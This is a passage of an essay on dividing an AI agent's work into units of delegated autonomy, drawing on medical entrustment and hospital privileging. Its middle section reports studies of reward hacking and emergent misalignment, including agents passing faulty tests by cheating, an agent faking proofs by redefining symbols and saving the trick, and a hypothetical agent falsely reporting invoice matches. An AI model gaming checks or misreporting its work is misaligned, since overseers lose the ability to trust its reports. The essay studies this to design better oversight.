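Michaud and colleagues call their toy task fairly contrived, and they didn't test whether the slimmed-down language model had lost its other skills. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) also offers a reason why skills might behave separately even when nothing in the network keeps them apart. In similar toy tasks, a network learns common skills much faster than rare ones, so it learns them in stages and the skills hardly affect each other during training.

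The finance manager can divide the agent's work without knowing any of this, because she grants autonomy based on what the agent does, not how its neurons are arranged. But entanglement matters when someone retrains the model. If the vendor improves its handling of scanned invoices, its handling of typed ones may change too, so she should test both again. The agent also still has the skill after she withdraws its authorization for a unit.

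### Integrity and benevolence

Competence isn't the only thing the manager relies on. In 2025, Gin, O’Sullivan and colleagues, in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposed that medical educators judge AI tools much as they judge trainees. Before educators let a tool screen medical school applications, for example, they would consider three characteristics:

- ability, or competence to perform the task accurately
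- integrity, or transparency and honesty
- benevolence, or alignment with ethical principles

*AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide to training medical physicists, says that trusting a trainee with a task includes trusting them to present results honestly, admit mistakes and know when to seek help.

Of ability, integrity and benevolence, only ability clearly belongs to a particular task. The other two are propensities, which could affect every unit at once. If the accounts agent reports matching an invoice it never opened, for example, the manager has learned little about its arithmetic but perhaps a lot about whether to believe its report on a payment.

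A little evidence for this comes from medical students. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* compared how often students had various problems in three different cases. Of 14 technical and cognitive problems with interviewing patients, seven were more common in some cases than in others. None of the problems with professionalism varied by case. We would expect this pattern if interviewing skill is specific to the case and professionalism isn't. But problems with physical examinations didn't vary either, and the study selected students who had failed. It also compared cases rather than individuals, so the result doesn't establish that the same students behaved badly each time.

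In *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) build on Gin and colleagues but ask whether educators can delegate a particular function to a tool, rather than whether the tool is trustworthy. Assessing each function separately works well for ability, since a chatbot might be fine for practising patient interviews and unsafe as the only judge of a student's communication. It works less well for integrity, because a firm could record one small dishonesty in each of five units and never notice that the agent is dishonest.

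### Whether bad behaviour spreads from one task to another

Training a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively when asked about things other than code. This didn't happen when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

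Researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect with reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, recounts that models that discovered these hacks while training on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. The Anthropic researchers prevented the spread by adding a line to the training prompt that described hacking as acceptable. They suspect that models learn from human text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the added line breaks the association. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary on their paper, objects that a solution that depends on the wording of a prompt does not fix the problem.

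These results come from training, so they matter most to a firm that trains an agent on its own records. If the accounts staff have been quietly approving mismatched invoices, training the agent on their work could affect how it handles other tasks as well as how it matches invoices.

Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that cheating could also spread without any training. He gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that opened a shared record and saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

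Much of this seems to happen because cheating looks permitted. Of 68 lone agents whose instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 did. Rejecting the cheats helped, but not enough. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them afterwards still cheated.

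Vaid then tested whether the cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. This is his most worrying result for a firm that grants autonomy skill by skill, because the agents cheated more often on a task whose own record contained no cheating.

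The same experiments also contain good reasons not to generalise too far:

- When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% without one. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the conversation and not from a lasting change in the agent.
- In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.
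- Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The carry-over experiments used a different model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.
- The second problem was another programming problem with a faulty test. Cheating on code and then cheating on more code is a much shorter step than, say, going from careless matching to misleading emails.

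Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, challenges Vaid's 94% figure with his own test. He planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied or removed the hack. Vaid's Claude agents also didn't copy cheats, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Both suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal.

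Agents can differ even within one group. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true, and it saved the trick in its memory for future runs. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. Even so, 86% of the agents didn't cheat. In another swarm, agents shared exploits on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat. So some of the apparent spread may just be agents that were already exploring how to cheat finding each other's work.

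A dishonest act in one unit may predict dishonesty in all the others. The evidence doesn't establish this, but it makes it likely enough to act on. If the accounts agent falsely reports a match, the finance manager should supervise all five kinds of work more closely until she knows why. She should also check the agent's conversation, notes and shared records, since clearing them may remove much of the problem.

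Good behaviour in a test should count for less, because Vaid's agents rarely cheated when working alone, and testing one agent on ordinary problems would have given little warning of what they did after seeing a cheat accepted. The manager could test for this by giving the agent an invoice that matches no order and a log in which another agent forced a similar invoice through and the system marked it "accepted". An honest agent would report that it can't find a match. Patil and colleagues warn that an AI system may regress without notice when its developer updates the model, so she would need to repeat this test after every update, even if the agent's work hasn't changed.

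## Setting the size of a unit: what medical training learned

Testing can show the finance manager that two kinds of invoice need separate treatment, but not when to stop dividing. Medical educators have worked on a similar problem for two decades. A medical licence covers so much work that no single educator could judge a trainee on all of it. Educators first tried assessing long lists of competencies, such as communication skill, but these often seemed too detached from ward work. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a professor of medical education in Utrecht, proposed a unit of intermediate size, the entrustable professional activity (EPA).

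*The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020), a guide for people who design training programmes, defines an EPA as "a unit of professional practice that can be fully entrusted to a trainee" who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. An example is "Managing patients with cataract". The distinction between EPAs, which describe work, and competencies, which describe people, resembles O\*NET's distinction between tasks and abilities.

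### What makes a good unit

Ten Cate and Taylor list 11 features of an EPA. Four of them bear directly on size:

- It has a clear beginning and end.
- A trainee can carry it out independently and reach a defined clinical outcome.
- A supervisor can observe the process and measure the outcome.
- It is clearly distinct from the other EPAs in the programme.

Several of the others exclude activities that aren't professional work. For example, organising birthday gifts for secretaries isn't an EPA, even if many doctors do it.

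Plenty of published EPAs fail these tests. *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* (Ten Cate, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists some of them. "Care for acute or new patients" is too broad to assess as one thing. "Managing the sad patient" can't be separated from other work, because patients with all sorts of illnesses are sad. "Demonstrating professional behaviour" is a habit, so it is hard to imagine a supervisor deciding that a trainee may now do it alone. Ten Cate and colleagues treat such habits as conditions for entrusting many different EPAs, and it would be sensible to treat an agent's honesty the same way.

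Another item on their list was identifying system failures and contributing to a culture of safety. The University of Minnesota used almost the same wording for one of the 13 EPAs it set its medical students. *Competency-Based Health Professions Education in Evolution* (Englander, Goldhamer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the school wanted at least 90% of students to reach indirect supervision on every EPA by the end of their core clinical placements, but met that target for only seven EPAs in the first 18 months. Staff narrowed the safety EPA's description to identifying errors, filing event reports and taking part in safety initiatives, and more students then made progress towards the goal. The new description gave supervisors specific activities to observe, but the students may not have become any safer.

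### Whole tasks, and work that someone always rechecks

Supervisors make small decisions about trust all day, such as whether to send a trainee to admit one patient. A formal entrustment decision lets the trainee do that kind of work under less supervision from then on. Ten Cate and Taylor argue that formal decisions should cover only whole tasks, because nobody can work autonomously on a step that happens only as part of a larger task. For example, a trainee who may make the first incision alone but not continue still needs a surgeon in the room.

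Ten Cate and Taylor also require that an EPA be a real contribution to health care, something that "does not have to be checked again." They call it a "sandbox activity" when a medical student ranks the possible diagnoses after seeing a patient and a supervisor always reviews the ranking before anyone acts on it. This is an excellent exercise, but nobody has entrusted the student with anything. A student nurse who takes a patient's temperature and enters it in the record without a double check has been given a true EPA, though a tiny one, because other people rely on the result.

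By this test, a firm hasn't entrusted an agent with anything it does at shadow or assist, because a person reviews every action first. The drafts may still save a lot of time, but a manager who reports that her agent has "40 skills at assist" has granted no autonomy yet and hasn't saved the reviewing time she hoped to save. Autonomous-sampled counts as entrustment because most of the results go out unchecked.

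The medical scale is similar. At level 1 a trainee may only observe. At level 2 the trainee acts with a supervisor in the room, and at level 3 with one quickly available. At level 4 the trainee works unsupervised, and at level 5 supervises more junior trainees. Formal decisions usually concern moves to levels 3, 4 and 5.

### The eight parts of a full description

People often treat an EPA's title as the whole EPA, and then disagree about what it includes. Ten Cate and Taylor therefore recommend describing each EPA in eight parts. The right-hand column shows these parts for one unit of the invented accounts agent's work.

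| Part of the description | Example for the accounts agent |
| --- | --- |
| Title | Scheduling small payments to known suppliers |
| Specification and limitations | Covers matched invoices under $500 from suppliers the firm has paid before. Excludes foreign currency and suppliers whose bank account has just changed |
| Potential risks in case of failure | Paying twice, paying late, sending money the firm can't get back |
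| Most relevant competency domains | Reading, arithmetic, noticing duplicates |
| Required knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | Applies the firm's payment terms; reports a doubtful invoice instead of forcing it through; has already scheduled payments with approval |
| Information sources for assessing progress | Tests on old invoices, the payment log, complaints from suppliers |
| Supervision level expected at each stage | Assist during the trial, autonomous-sampled afterwards |
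| Time to expiry if not practised | Six months without use, or any update to the model |

A unit's title should name a continuing activity in the plural ("assessing patients", not "assess a patient"), because the decision covers future cases as well as the one the supervisor just watched. It also shouldn't offer a choice, because a title like "Give or receive a patient handover" leaves unclear which of the two the trainee has mastered.

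The size of the unit depends most on the specification and limitations, which list the smaller activities included in the grant. The trainee must have mastered all of them, even those that don't come up every time. Ten Cate and Taylor want hospitals to recognise an EPA that a trainee earned elsewhere, but they allow for a period of adjustment. A resident trusted with complex deliveries in a general hospital may need supervision again in a referral centre where every case is highly complex. A firm that buys an agent with a good record at other companies has the same reason to supervise it more closely at first.

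The risks were added to the format later. Assessors tend to think about what a decision means for the trainee and forget about future patients. Struggling trainees also tend to be promoted when nobody has enough evidence to justify holding them back. An agent could easily benefit from the same default, because it is tempting to widen its autonomy after three months without a recorded failure, whether or not anyone was looking for failures.

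### Why 20 to 30

Units of very different sizes can pass the tests, so the tests don't settle how large a unit should be. Measuring blood pressure may be the first thing a hospital trusts a medical student to do unchecked. It is part of a full physical examination, which is part of a standard outpatient consultation. Ten Cate and colleagues call the smaller EPAs nested, and say there is no easy answer about the right breadth. A consultation would be too much for the new student, but a doctor about to finish training should be trusted with far more than measuring blood pressure.

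They base the number on how many formal decisions make sense. Each decision should be a significant step in a trainee's responsibility, and hundreds of small ones would lose that significance. They recommend not many more than 10 a year, or around 30 over a three-year residency. That agrees with the original advice of 20 to 30 EPAs for a residency programme, although Stephan, Cheung and van der Vleuten (2022) note in *Entrustable Professional Activities and Learning* that educators have since suggested fewer. Published programmes range from four EPAs for a first year of psychiatry to 76 for three years of family medicine, which works out to about 25 decisions a year.

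The other reason to limit the number of units is that assessors have limited time. Family medicine in South Africa started from a list of 245 clinical skills. *Development of entrustable professional activities for family medicine in South Africa* says there is no correct number of EPAs, but that too few won't represent the work adequately and too many will overwhelm the trainers. According to *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa*, the specialty's educators began by writing EPAs for specific skills but moved to larger ones, such as managing a district hospital's operating list. They expect to need 30 to 40 for a four-year programme.

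This is practical advice from experienced people, not a finding from an experiment that compared programmes with different numbers of EPAs. Following it doesn't guarantee that trainees will find the load reasonable. Stephan and colleagues interviewed 12 psychiatry trainees in New Zealand, who needed 25 to 30 EPAs over five years and completed about six a year in the first three. All 12 thought this excessive. They said they learned better in the stages with fewer EPAs and rushed to finish the paperwork in the stage with the most. But every EPA required at least three assessments, and some EPAs had little to do with the trainee's current placement, so the number of EPAs was only part of what they disliked.

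### Competence by Design

In 2017 the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada, which sets the standards for specialist training, launched a national programme, Competence by Design, that divides a residency into four stages, each with its own EPAs. A competence committee reviews a resident's records, decides which EPAs the resident has achieved, and recommends promotion to the next stage, as *Design and Implementation of a National Program of Assessment Model* explains.

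The new system replaced one supervisor's retrospective assessment every four weeks with frequent observations by many supervisors, each recorded in an electronic portfolio. *Competence By Design* (Frank, Karpinski and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of one specialty's first year, in which the number of assessments per trainee rose from fewer than 20 to between 90 and 230.

Residents had to arrange most of these observations themselves. In a 2022 survey led by the Royal College, 73% said the change had harmed their health and wellness. *Motivations for Entrustable Professional Activity Assessment* (2024) reports that 95 of 107 residents at the University of Alberta asked for assessments mainly because the programme required them. Some admitted to "cherry-picking", or requesting the form only from a supervisor who had seen them do well. The extra records therefore gave the committees a flattering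 sample of residents' work. A manager would have the same problem if the vendor chose which of an agent's runs she saw.

In its April 2023 *Commitment to Action*, the Royal College acknowledged the burden and conceded that programmes were using EPAs to assemble "excessive data points". The document says the recommended numbers of observations are not quotas and that accreditation surveyors won't audit them. Each programme can decide how many observations it needs, and EPAs should not be the only evidence behind a decision.

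The larger changes came in July 2024. The Royal College's Adaptations Plan asks each specialty's committee to look for cuts to the observations, the different clinical contexts in which they must happen, the milestones (component skills) on the forms, and the EPAs themselves. The Royal College's *CBD Adaptations Plan Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) adds that EPAs stay mandatory, that only the national committees may reword them, and that revising every specialty's standards will take several years. Englander and colleagues describe the revised model, CBD 2.0, as having flexible targets, more written comments in place of numerical ratings, and more kinds of assessment besides EPA forms.

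Canada therefore kept its units and required less evidence for each. This was probably the quickest remedy available, because a college can relax a target with a single announcement, whereas redrawing the units takes years of committee work. Requiring less evidence also cuts the workload roughly in proportion, as having fewer units would. A programme with 30 EPAs that wants five observations of each in each of two contexts needs 300 observations, and halving any one of the three numbers halves the total. Because units are slow to redraw, an organisation dividing up an agent's job for the first time has a good reason to begin with fewer than it thinks it needs.

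It can also reserve formal assessment for the units where mistakes do the most harm. *Lessons learned spanning 17 years of experience* describes a nationwide training plan, the third in a series, whose designers separated outcomes that need formal assessment, partly for patient safety, from those that supervisors can track through reflection and written feedback.

### Too many units or a bad form?

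Some of the Canadian burden came from the design of the assessment forms rather than from how the work was divided. *Assessment burden by design* (Ismaeel, Riggs and colleagues, 2025) compared the forms used for the same EPA by all 14 Canadian emergency medicine programmes that had adopted Competence by Design. The forms took between 12 and 47 clicks to complete. They also differed in their mandatory fields, the number of comment boxes, and whether the resident could fill in part of the form beforehand. For a resident with 230 observations, the total would be about 2,800 clicks with the shortest form and 10,800 with the longest, and merging EPAs would not close the gap between the forms.

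Ismaeel and colleagues compared designs but didn't measure how long the forms took or how people felt about them. Filling in the forms may not be the main problem. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* cites an average of three minutes per form in a radiology residency, which would put 230 forms at under 12 hours. Finding the right patient and a willing supervisor on the same day, and then chasing the supervisor for the form, could easily take longer. Englander and colleagues list several obstacles of this kind, including required contexts that seldom came up in the clinic, uneven support from leaders, and doubts among both residents and supervisors about whether the assessments were worth doing. Programmes that already assessed residents daily had much less trouble.

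If the finance manager's reviewers complain, she should watch them work before she merges any units. They may be approving too many kinds of thing, or they may be opening three screens to see one invoice, which a developer could fix in an afternoon.

### Nested units in surgery

Surgeons have recently pushed in the opposite direction. Most EPAs describe what a trainee should be able to do late in training, so a surgical resident halfway through can improve a great deal without qualifying for a new one. Murillo, Gomes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Development of Nested Entrustable Professional Activities* that this hides real progress, discourages residents and lets those who are struggling go unnoticed for longer.

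Each of the 10 nested EPAs is a smaller operating-room task within an existing EPA. Each has descriptions of performance in four domains (anatomy, surgical technique, potential errors and operative steps) at four levels of autonomy, for a total of 160 descriptions. Fifteen surgeons voted on the wording. At least 80% of them agreed on 136 descriptions in the first round, and they accepted the rest, after revision, in the second. All 15 belonged to one residency programme, and the vote established only that they found the descriptions acceptable. It is still unknown whether nested EPAs identify struggling residents sooner.

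Small units take a lot of writing, since 10 of them needed 160 pieces of text. But the surgeons' complaint and the Canadian one are compatible, because an organisation can measure competence in smaller units than it uses to grant autonomy. Educators in internal medicine already record small "observable practice activities", such as adjusting insulin to glucose readings, and group them into larger EPAs for the formal decision. The finance manager could track how often the agent misreads an amount, misses a duplicate or picks the wrong order, and still make only one decision about matching invoices. She should grant a nested unit separately only if it is useful on its own, as a blood pressure reading is.

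### Two accounts units that fail

The tests from medicine reject both of the units below.

| Test | Reading the amount on an invoice | Handling accounts payable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear beginning and end | Yes | No; invoices keep arriving and disputes overlap |
| Independent, with a defined outcome | No; the number is useless until someone matches the invoice | Too many outcomes to define as one |
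| Observable and measurable | Yes | Only piece by piece |
| Distinct from other units | No; it is a step in matching | No; it contains all the others |

Granting full autonomy for reading alone, as in the first table of supervision levels, is harmless but achieves very little. It makes more sense to combine the two as "matching invoices to orders", which begins when an invoice arrives and ends when the agent either records a match or passes the invoice to a person. Someone later in the process can then rely on the result. "Accounts payable" is too broad, like "care for acute or new patients", and the manager would have to break it up before she could test it.

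Changing a supplier's bank account, by contrast, is a whole task. It begins with the supplier's request and ends with a verified number in the record, and every later payment depends on it. It should be a separate unit even though it is much shorter than matching.

### Where agents differ from trainees

Part of the case for large EPAs is about the trainee's motivation, which doesn't apply to an agent because it won't become cynical after repeated assessments. The firm can also run the agent on 1,000 old invoices overnight. The advice to use 20 to 30 EPAs is therefore no reason to limit how many things the manager tests. It is a better guide to how many separate grants of autonomy she and her staff can keep track of, because they still have to read the samples and keep the descriptions current.

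Medical educators can also leave more unsaid. A resident who can examine a patient can nearly always take a blood pressure, so a supervisor who trusts them with the first can usually trust them with the second. The accounts agent, by contrast, was much worse at scanned invoices than at typed ones. Supervisors also expect trainees to recognise the limits of their competence, and ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking them what they will do when they don't know what to do. An agent could answer that question perfectly and still carry on when it ought to stop, as the agents Zhang and colleagues tested often did. The limits on what an agent may do therefore need to be much more explicit than a trainee's, and software should enforce them wherever possible.

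Permission also expires for different reasons. Doctors lose skills they don't practise, so an EPA can lapse after anything from weeks to years of disuse. A model's ability to read invoices doesn't fade with disuse, but its vendor can replace the model overnight. An update is a more important trigger for expiry than the six-month limit in the accounts example, which is there mainly because the firm's suppliers and forms will have changed.

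A hospital also entrusts one trainee at a time, whereas the firm grants a unit to every running copy of its agent, and the copies will probably all misread the same odd invoice in the same way. A new clerk who misunderstood a supplier's discount might get three invoices wrong before a colleague noticed, while the agent could get 300 wrong in a morning. A unit that would suit the clerk may therefore be too large for the agent unless the firm also limits how many payments the agent can schedule in a day.

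## Bundling units with exceptions: scope-of-practice law and hospital privileges

The finance manager could approve several units in one decision and write down the exceptions. American hospitals often do this with a new surgeon who is competent at most procedures in her specialty but perhaps not all.

A surgeon can perform an operation only if the law and her hospital both allow it. The law sets her profession's scope of practice, which is the range of activities its members may perform. The hospital grants her individual clinical privileges, which are the activities she may perform there.

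### Ontario's 14 controlled acts

Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* lists 14 "controlled acts", including setting a broken bone, giving an injection, prescribing a drug and delivering a baby. A person providing health care may perform one only if the law authorizes their profession to do it or an authorized professional has delegated it to them. Many definitions combine an action with a condition. For example, telling a patient a diagnosis is a controlled act only if the patient can be expected to rely on it.

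Ontario has 27 regulated health professions, and most of them may perform some controlled acts. *Regulated health professions*, a provincial government guide, lists what each may do. Dietitians may prick a patient's skin to take a blood reading, while physicians may diagnose, prescribe and do much else. The guide mentions no controlled acts for kinesiologists or homeopaths. Professions can also share an act. For example, chiropractors, physiotherapists and physicians may all communicate a diagnosis.

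Anyone competent may provide most other health care, such as giving a patient medicine to swallow. CRTO's *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts*, guidance from the regulator of Ontario's respiratory therapists, describes this care as "public domain".

A list of physical acts inevitably covers some things that nobody wanted to restrict. Ontario's *Controlled Acts* (1996), a regulation under the Act, exempts tattooing and ear piercing, which would otherwise be restricted because they go below the surface of the skin. Some exemptions are as narrow as letting registered nurses prescribe a 0.9% salt solution to set up an intravenous line and keep it open. Ontario has amended this regulation more than 20 times but has changed the list of acts itself through only one statute, in 2007. A firm that writes a short list of restricted actions for its agents should expect to spend most of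 its effort on the exceptions too.

### Delegation and the general harm clause

A professional who delegates a controlled act must follow any regulations for their own profession and, if the person they delegate to is also regulated, any for that person's profession. The OMA, which represents Ontario's physicians, describes two ways to delegate. A direct order covers one treatment for one patient at a specific time. A medical directive is written and covers any patient who meets its criteria. The finance manager gives something like a direct order when she approves a single payment. A unit such as "schedule matched invoices under $500 from known suppliers" is closer to a medical directive.

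According to the CRTO, professionals can delegate performing a controlled act but not ordering it. This would be a sensible rule for bank account changes if the manager ever moves them from shadow to assist. An employee would phone the supplier, decide that the request is genuine and order the change, and the agent would only enter the new number.

No list can anticipate every dangerous act, so the law also has a general harm clause. It forbids anyone except a professional working within their scope of practice to treat or advise a person about their health where serious bodily harm is reasonably foreseeable. This includes harm from something left out of the treatment or advice. Someone with no training who persuades a diabetic to stop taking insulin has probably performed no controlled act, but would probably break this rule.

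The clause therefore covers dangerous conduct outside the list, but it doesn't apply to emergency first aid, treatment of a member of one's own household, controlled acts that a professional has properly delegated, or treatment under a professional's direction that falls within that professional's scope. It also doesn't cover professionals who do harm while working within their own scope, but their regulator can investigate and discipline them.

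A firm could give its agent a similar instruction, such as "do nothing that could foreseeably cause a serious loss". This might help a little, and it would give reviewers a standard to apply afterwards, but it relies on the agent's judgement. Ontario can leave most activity open partly because people have some sense of danger and fear the penalties. The firm has much less reason to assume either of an agent, so it should follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults and block whatever it hasn't granted. A list of restricted acts is still useful for identifying what no one may include in a bundle without separate approval.

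### Reserving a whole field

Canadian provinces traditionally gave each health profession its own statute and an exclusive scope of practice, which reserves a whole field for that profession (Leslie, Moore and colleagues, 2021, *Regulating health professional scopes of practice*). Ontario's 1991 Act began a move towards overlapping scopes, with restrictions only on the riskier activities.

Anyone who reserves a field of work for one profession has to decide where that field ends. Nelson Hardiman, an American law firm, describes a case in which a court held that any "sizing up" of a patient's physical or mental condition was diagnosis, and so part of the practice of medicine. Taken literally, that could include a yoga teacher who notices that a student's back hurts. Hilliard and Johnson, in *State Practice Acts of Licensed Health Professions*, argue that American law needs firm boundaries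 because the professions' work overlaps. They also acknowledge that a profession can use its practice act to stop others from taking over its territory.

Strict scope-of-practice laws can leave patients without care. Leslie and colleagues cite a 2018 study of nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training. In areas short of health professionals, the supply of nurse practitioners was highest in the states that let them work more independently. The states could differ in other ways, but requiring nurse practitioners to work under a physician tends to keep them where the physicians are.

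Rules on controlled acts can also be too rigid. A 2018 report for the Ontario government, which Leslie and colleagues also cite, objected that professionals aren't allowed to perform a controlled act outside their profession's list even if they can demonstrate competence at it. A hospital can't solve this problem by granting a privilege, because it can only narrow what the law allows.

Company-wide rules for agents have the same effect on managers. The rule "no agent may edit supplier records" stops a finance manager from letting her agent correct a phone number, however well it does in tests. A narrower rule, "no agent may change a bank account unless an employee orders it", prevents the dangerous act and lets her decide which other edits the agent may make. Company-wide rules should therefore be few and narrow.

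### From 200 procedures to core privileges

A physician's licence covers far more than any one physician does well, so hospitals have to specify which procedures each physician may perform. Many American hospitals used to do this with what their staff called a "laundry list". Loeffler's *From laundry lists to core privileges* describes the usual process, in which applicants received a long list of procedures, sometimes hundreds from across the whole organization, and selected the ones they wanted to perform. Because the lists were so long, hospitals often set no minimum criteria for each procedure. This made it hard to judge applicants consistently, even though the lists divided their work finely.

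Horty Springer (2015), a law firm that advises hospitals, answered a question from a hospital whose form listed more than 200 procedures. The firm said many hospitals had switched to "core" privileges but defined them vaguely, as more or less anything a physician would have learned in residency. Regulators disliked this because nobody really knew what the physician was allowed to do.

In the version Horty Springer recommends, a core is a list of specific procedures that require similar education, training and experience. Anything else is a "special privilege", which applicants can request only if they show the additional training or experience it requires.

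### "Assessed and not assumed"

The rule behind this version comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and sets conditions for participating hospitals. In a letter to the state agencies that inspect hospitals, CMS (2004) accepted that a hospital could have a standard list of privileges for each category of practitioner. The list should contain activities that most practitioners in the category can do and that the hospital can support. But each practitioner's ability to perform each activity "must be assessed and not assumed", and the hospital has to change the list for anyone who isn't competent at everything on it.

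The letter's other requirements would also suit a firm that is granting autonomy to an agent:

- A licence or a specialist certificate isn't enough to justify any privilege.
- A practitioner who wants to do something beyond the standard list needs evidence of additional qualifications and competence.
- The hospital can't grant a privilege for something it doesn't do, however skilled the practitioner is.
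- The medical staff assess the practitioner and make a recommendation, but only the hospital's governing body can grant the privilege.
- The medical staff must reappraise each practitioner at least every 24 months, or more often if state law requires it.

The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, guidance from an organization that accredits hospitals, requires a period of close evaluation for every new privilege, with no exemption for certification, experience or reputation. For an agent, the closest equivalent to a specialist certificate is the vendor's benchmark results.

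The 24-month rule has since weakened. Where state law doesn't set an interval, the inspection guidance in CMS's *A-0340* (2008) only recommends 24 months, and CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) did not change that passage. The Joint Commission extended its own limit from two years to three in February 2023, unless the law requires a shorter one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Law May Limit Hospitals’ Ability to Adopt The Joint Commission’s Revised Reappointment Timeframe Standards*. Either interval would be far too long for an agent if its vendor updates the model every few months.

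The Joint Commission neither requires nor forbids bundles. Its *Privileging Process* sets conditions for hospitals that use them. The hospital must define exactly which activities the bundle includes and evaluate the applicant's training and current competence for each. Applicants must have a clear way to ask the hospital to remove activities they don't want to do, and the hospital must remove any they can't do competently. It must then tell the applicant and the relevant departments whether it granted the full bundle or a modified one, and list every modification.

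Hospitals don't always manage this. Joint Commission slides (2026) list the scope of privileges and the criteria for granting them among the medical staff standards its surveyors cited most often in 2025.

### A bundle for the accounts agent

The finance manager can copy this design. She lists the tasks in a default bundle, removes any that this agent does badly, and requires extra proof for tasks outside the bundle. Suppose she calls the bundle "routine invoice processing" and sets its supervision level at autonomous-sampled.

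| Activity | Place in the design | Decision for this agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match typed invoices to orders | In the bundle | Granted; 891 of 900 correct |
| Match scanned invoices to orders | In the bundle | Removed; 80 of 100 correct, so it stays at assist |
| Correct suppliers' addresses and phone numbers | In the bundle | Granted after its own test |
| Schedule payments under $500 to known suppliers | In the bundle | Granted after its own test |
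| Ask for a missing order number, using a fixed template | In the bundle | Granted after its own test |
| Schedule larger payments, or payments to new suppliers | Extra proof needed | Stays at assist |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Extra proof needed, including tests with forged requests | Stays at shadow |
| Run the payroll | Unavailable, because another company does it | Blocked |

The bundle describes the job, so it stays the same when the agent changes, and only the exceptions, which describe the agent, may need updating. When the vendor releases a new model, the manager has to retest the agent on all five activities. If the new model reads scans well, she restores that activity, and if it makes more mistakes with addresses than the old one did, she removes that one. An agent from another vendor could start from the same bundle and have different exceptions.

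The manager should trust her default bundle less than a hospital trusts its own. Surgeons in the same specialty have had similar training, and a hospital has seen many of them, so it has some idea of what most can do. Her bundle is mainly a guess about which activities belong together in the job. She can use it to decide what to test, but it's hardly evidence that an agent will pass.

She also has to make sure the exceptions reach the people and software that rely on them. A clerk who hears that the agent "does invoices now" may stop checking the scanned ones. The Joint Commission's requirement that notices list each modification helps prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

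### What bundling saves

If the manager still has to test every activity, bundling saves her little or no testing. It mostly leaves her with fewer decisions to make and her staff with less to remember. If each of the five activities is either in the bundle at the default level or out of it at a fixed fallback level, there are only 2⁵, or 32, combinations of settings, compared with 1,024 for separate units. Her staff can learn the default and one exception instead of five settings.

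Bundling can also reduce the work of writing criteria. Activities that need similar skills can share a standard for what counts as a mistake, how many mistakes are acceptable and who reviews them. She should then be less likely to end up with the problem Loeffler describes, a long list with no criteria.

Hospitals can also cut down on assessment. Joint Commission's *Standards BoosterPak for Focused Professional Practice Evaluation/Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE/OPPE)* (2013) suggests grouping very similar privileges and evaluating, for example, any ten cases from the group to judge competence at all of them, as long as the ten don't all come from one privilege. Reviewing ten cases for each of 200 procedures would take 2,000 reviews, but only 200 reviews if the hospital could sort the procedures into 20 groups of ten.

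This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "assessed and not assumed". Ten cases from a group of ten procedures could easily leave out some of them, so the hospital would infer competence at those from the others. The inference is reasonable for a surgeon if the procedures use the same techniques and she has trained in all of them.

Approving a bundle of skills from a small sample of work is riskier for an agent. The accounts agent got 97.1% of 1,000 invoices right, so ten random invoices would contain no mistakes about three times in four. More than a third of such samples would contain no scanned invoices. The manager could therefore approve typed and scanned invoices together after a perfect score and never see the agent's main weakness. Testing takes her so little effort that she should test each type of invoice separately, even if she approves them together.

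The same Joint Commission guidance advises that a review of one privilege shouldn't affect a practitioner's other privileges in good standing. This makes sense for an agent's mistakes, since trouble with addresses is no reason to stop it matching typed invoices. It doesn't make sense for dishonesty, which could affect the whole bundle. The guidance also suggests that hospitals track two or three general measures for all medical staff, such as professional behaviour. The manager could track honest reporting in the same way and, if the agent fails on it, return all the activities to assist in one decision.

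## Working out how much evidence each unit needs

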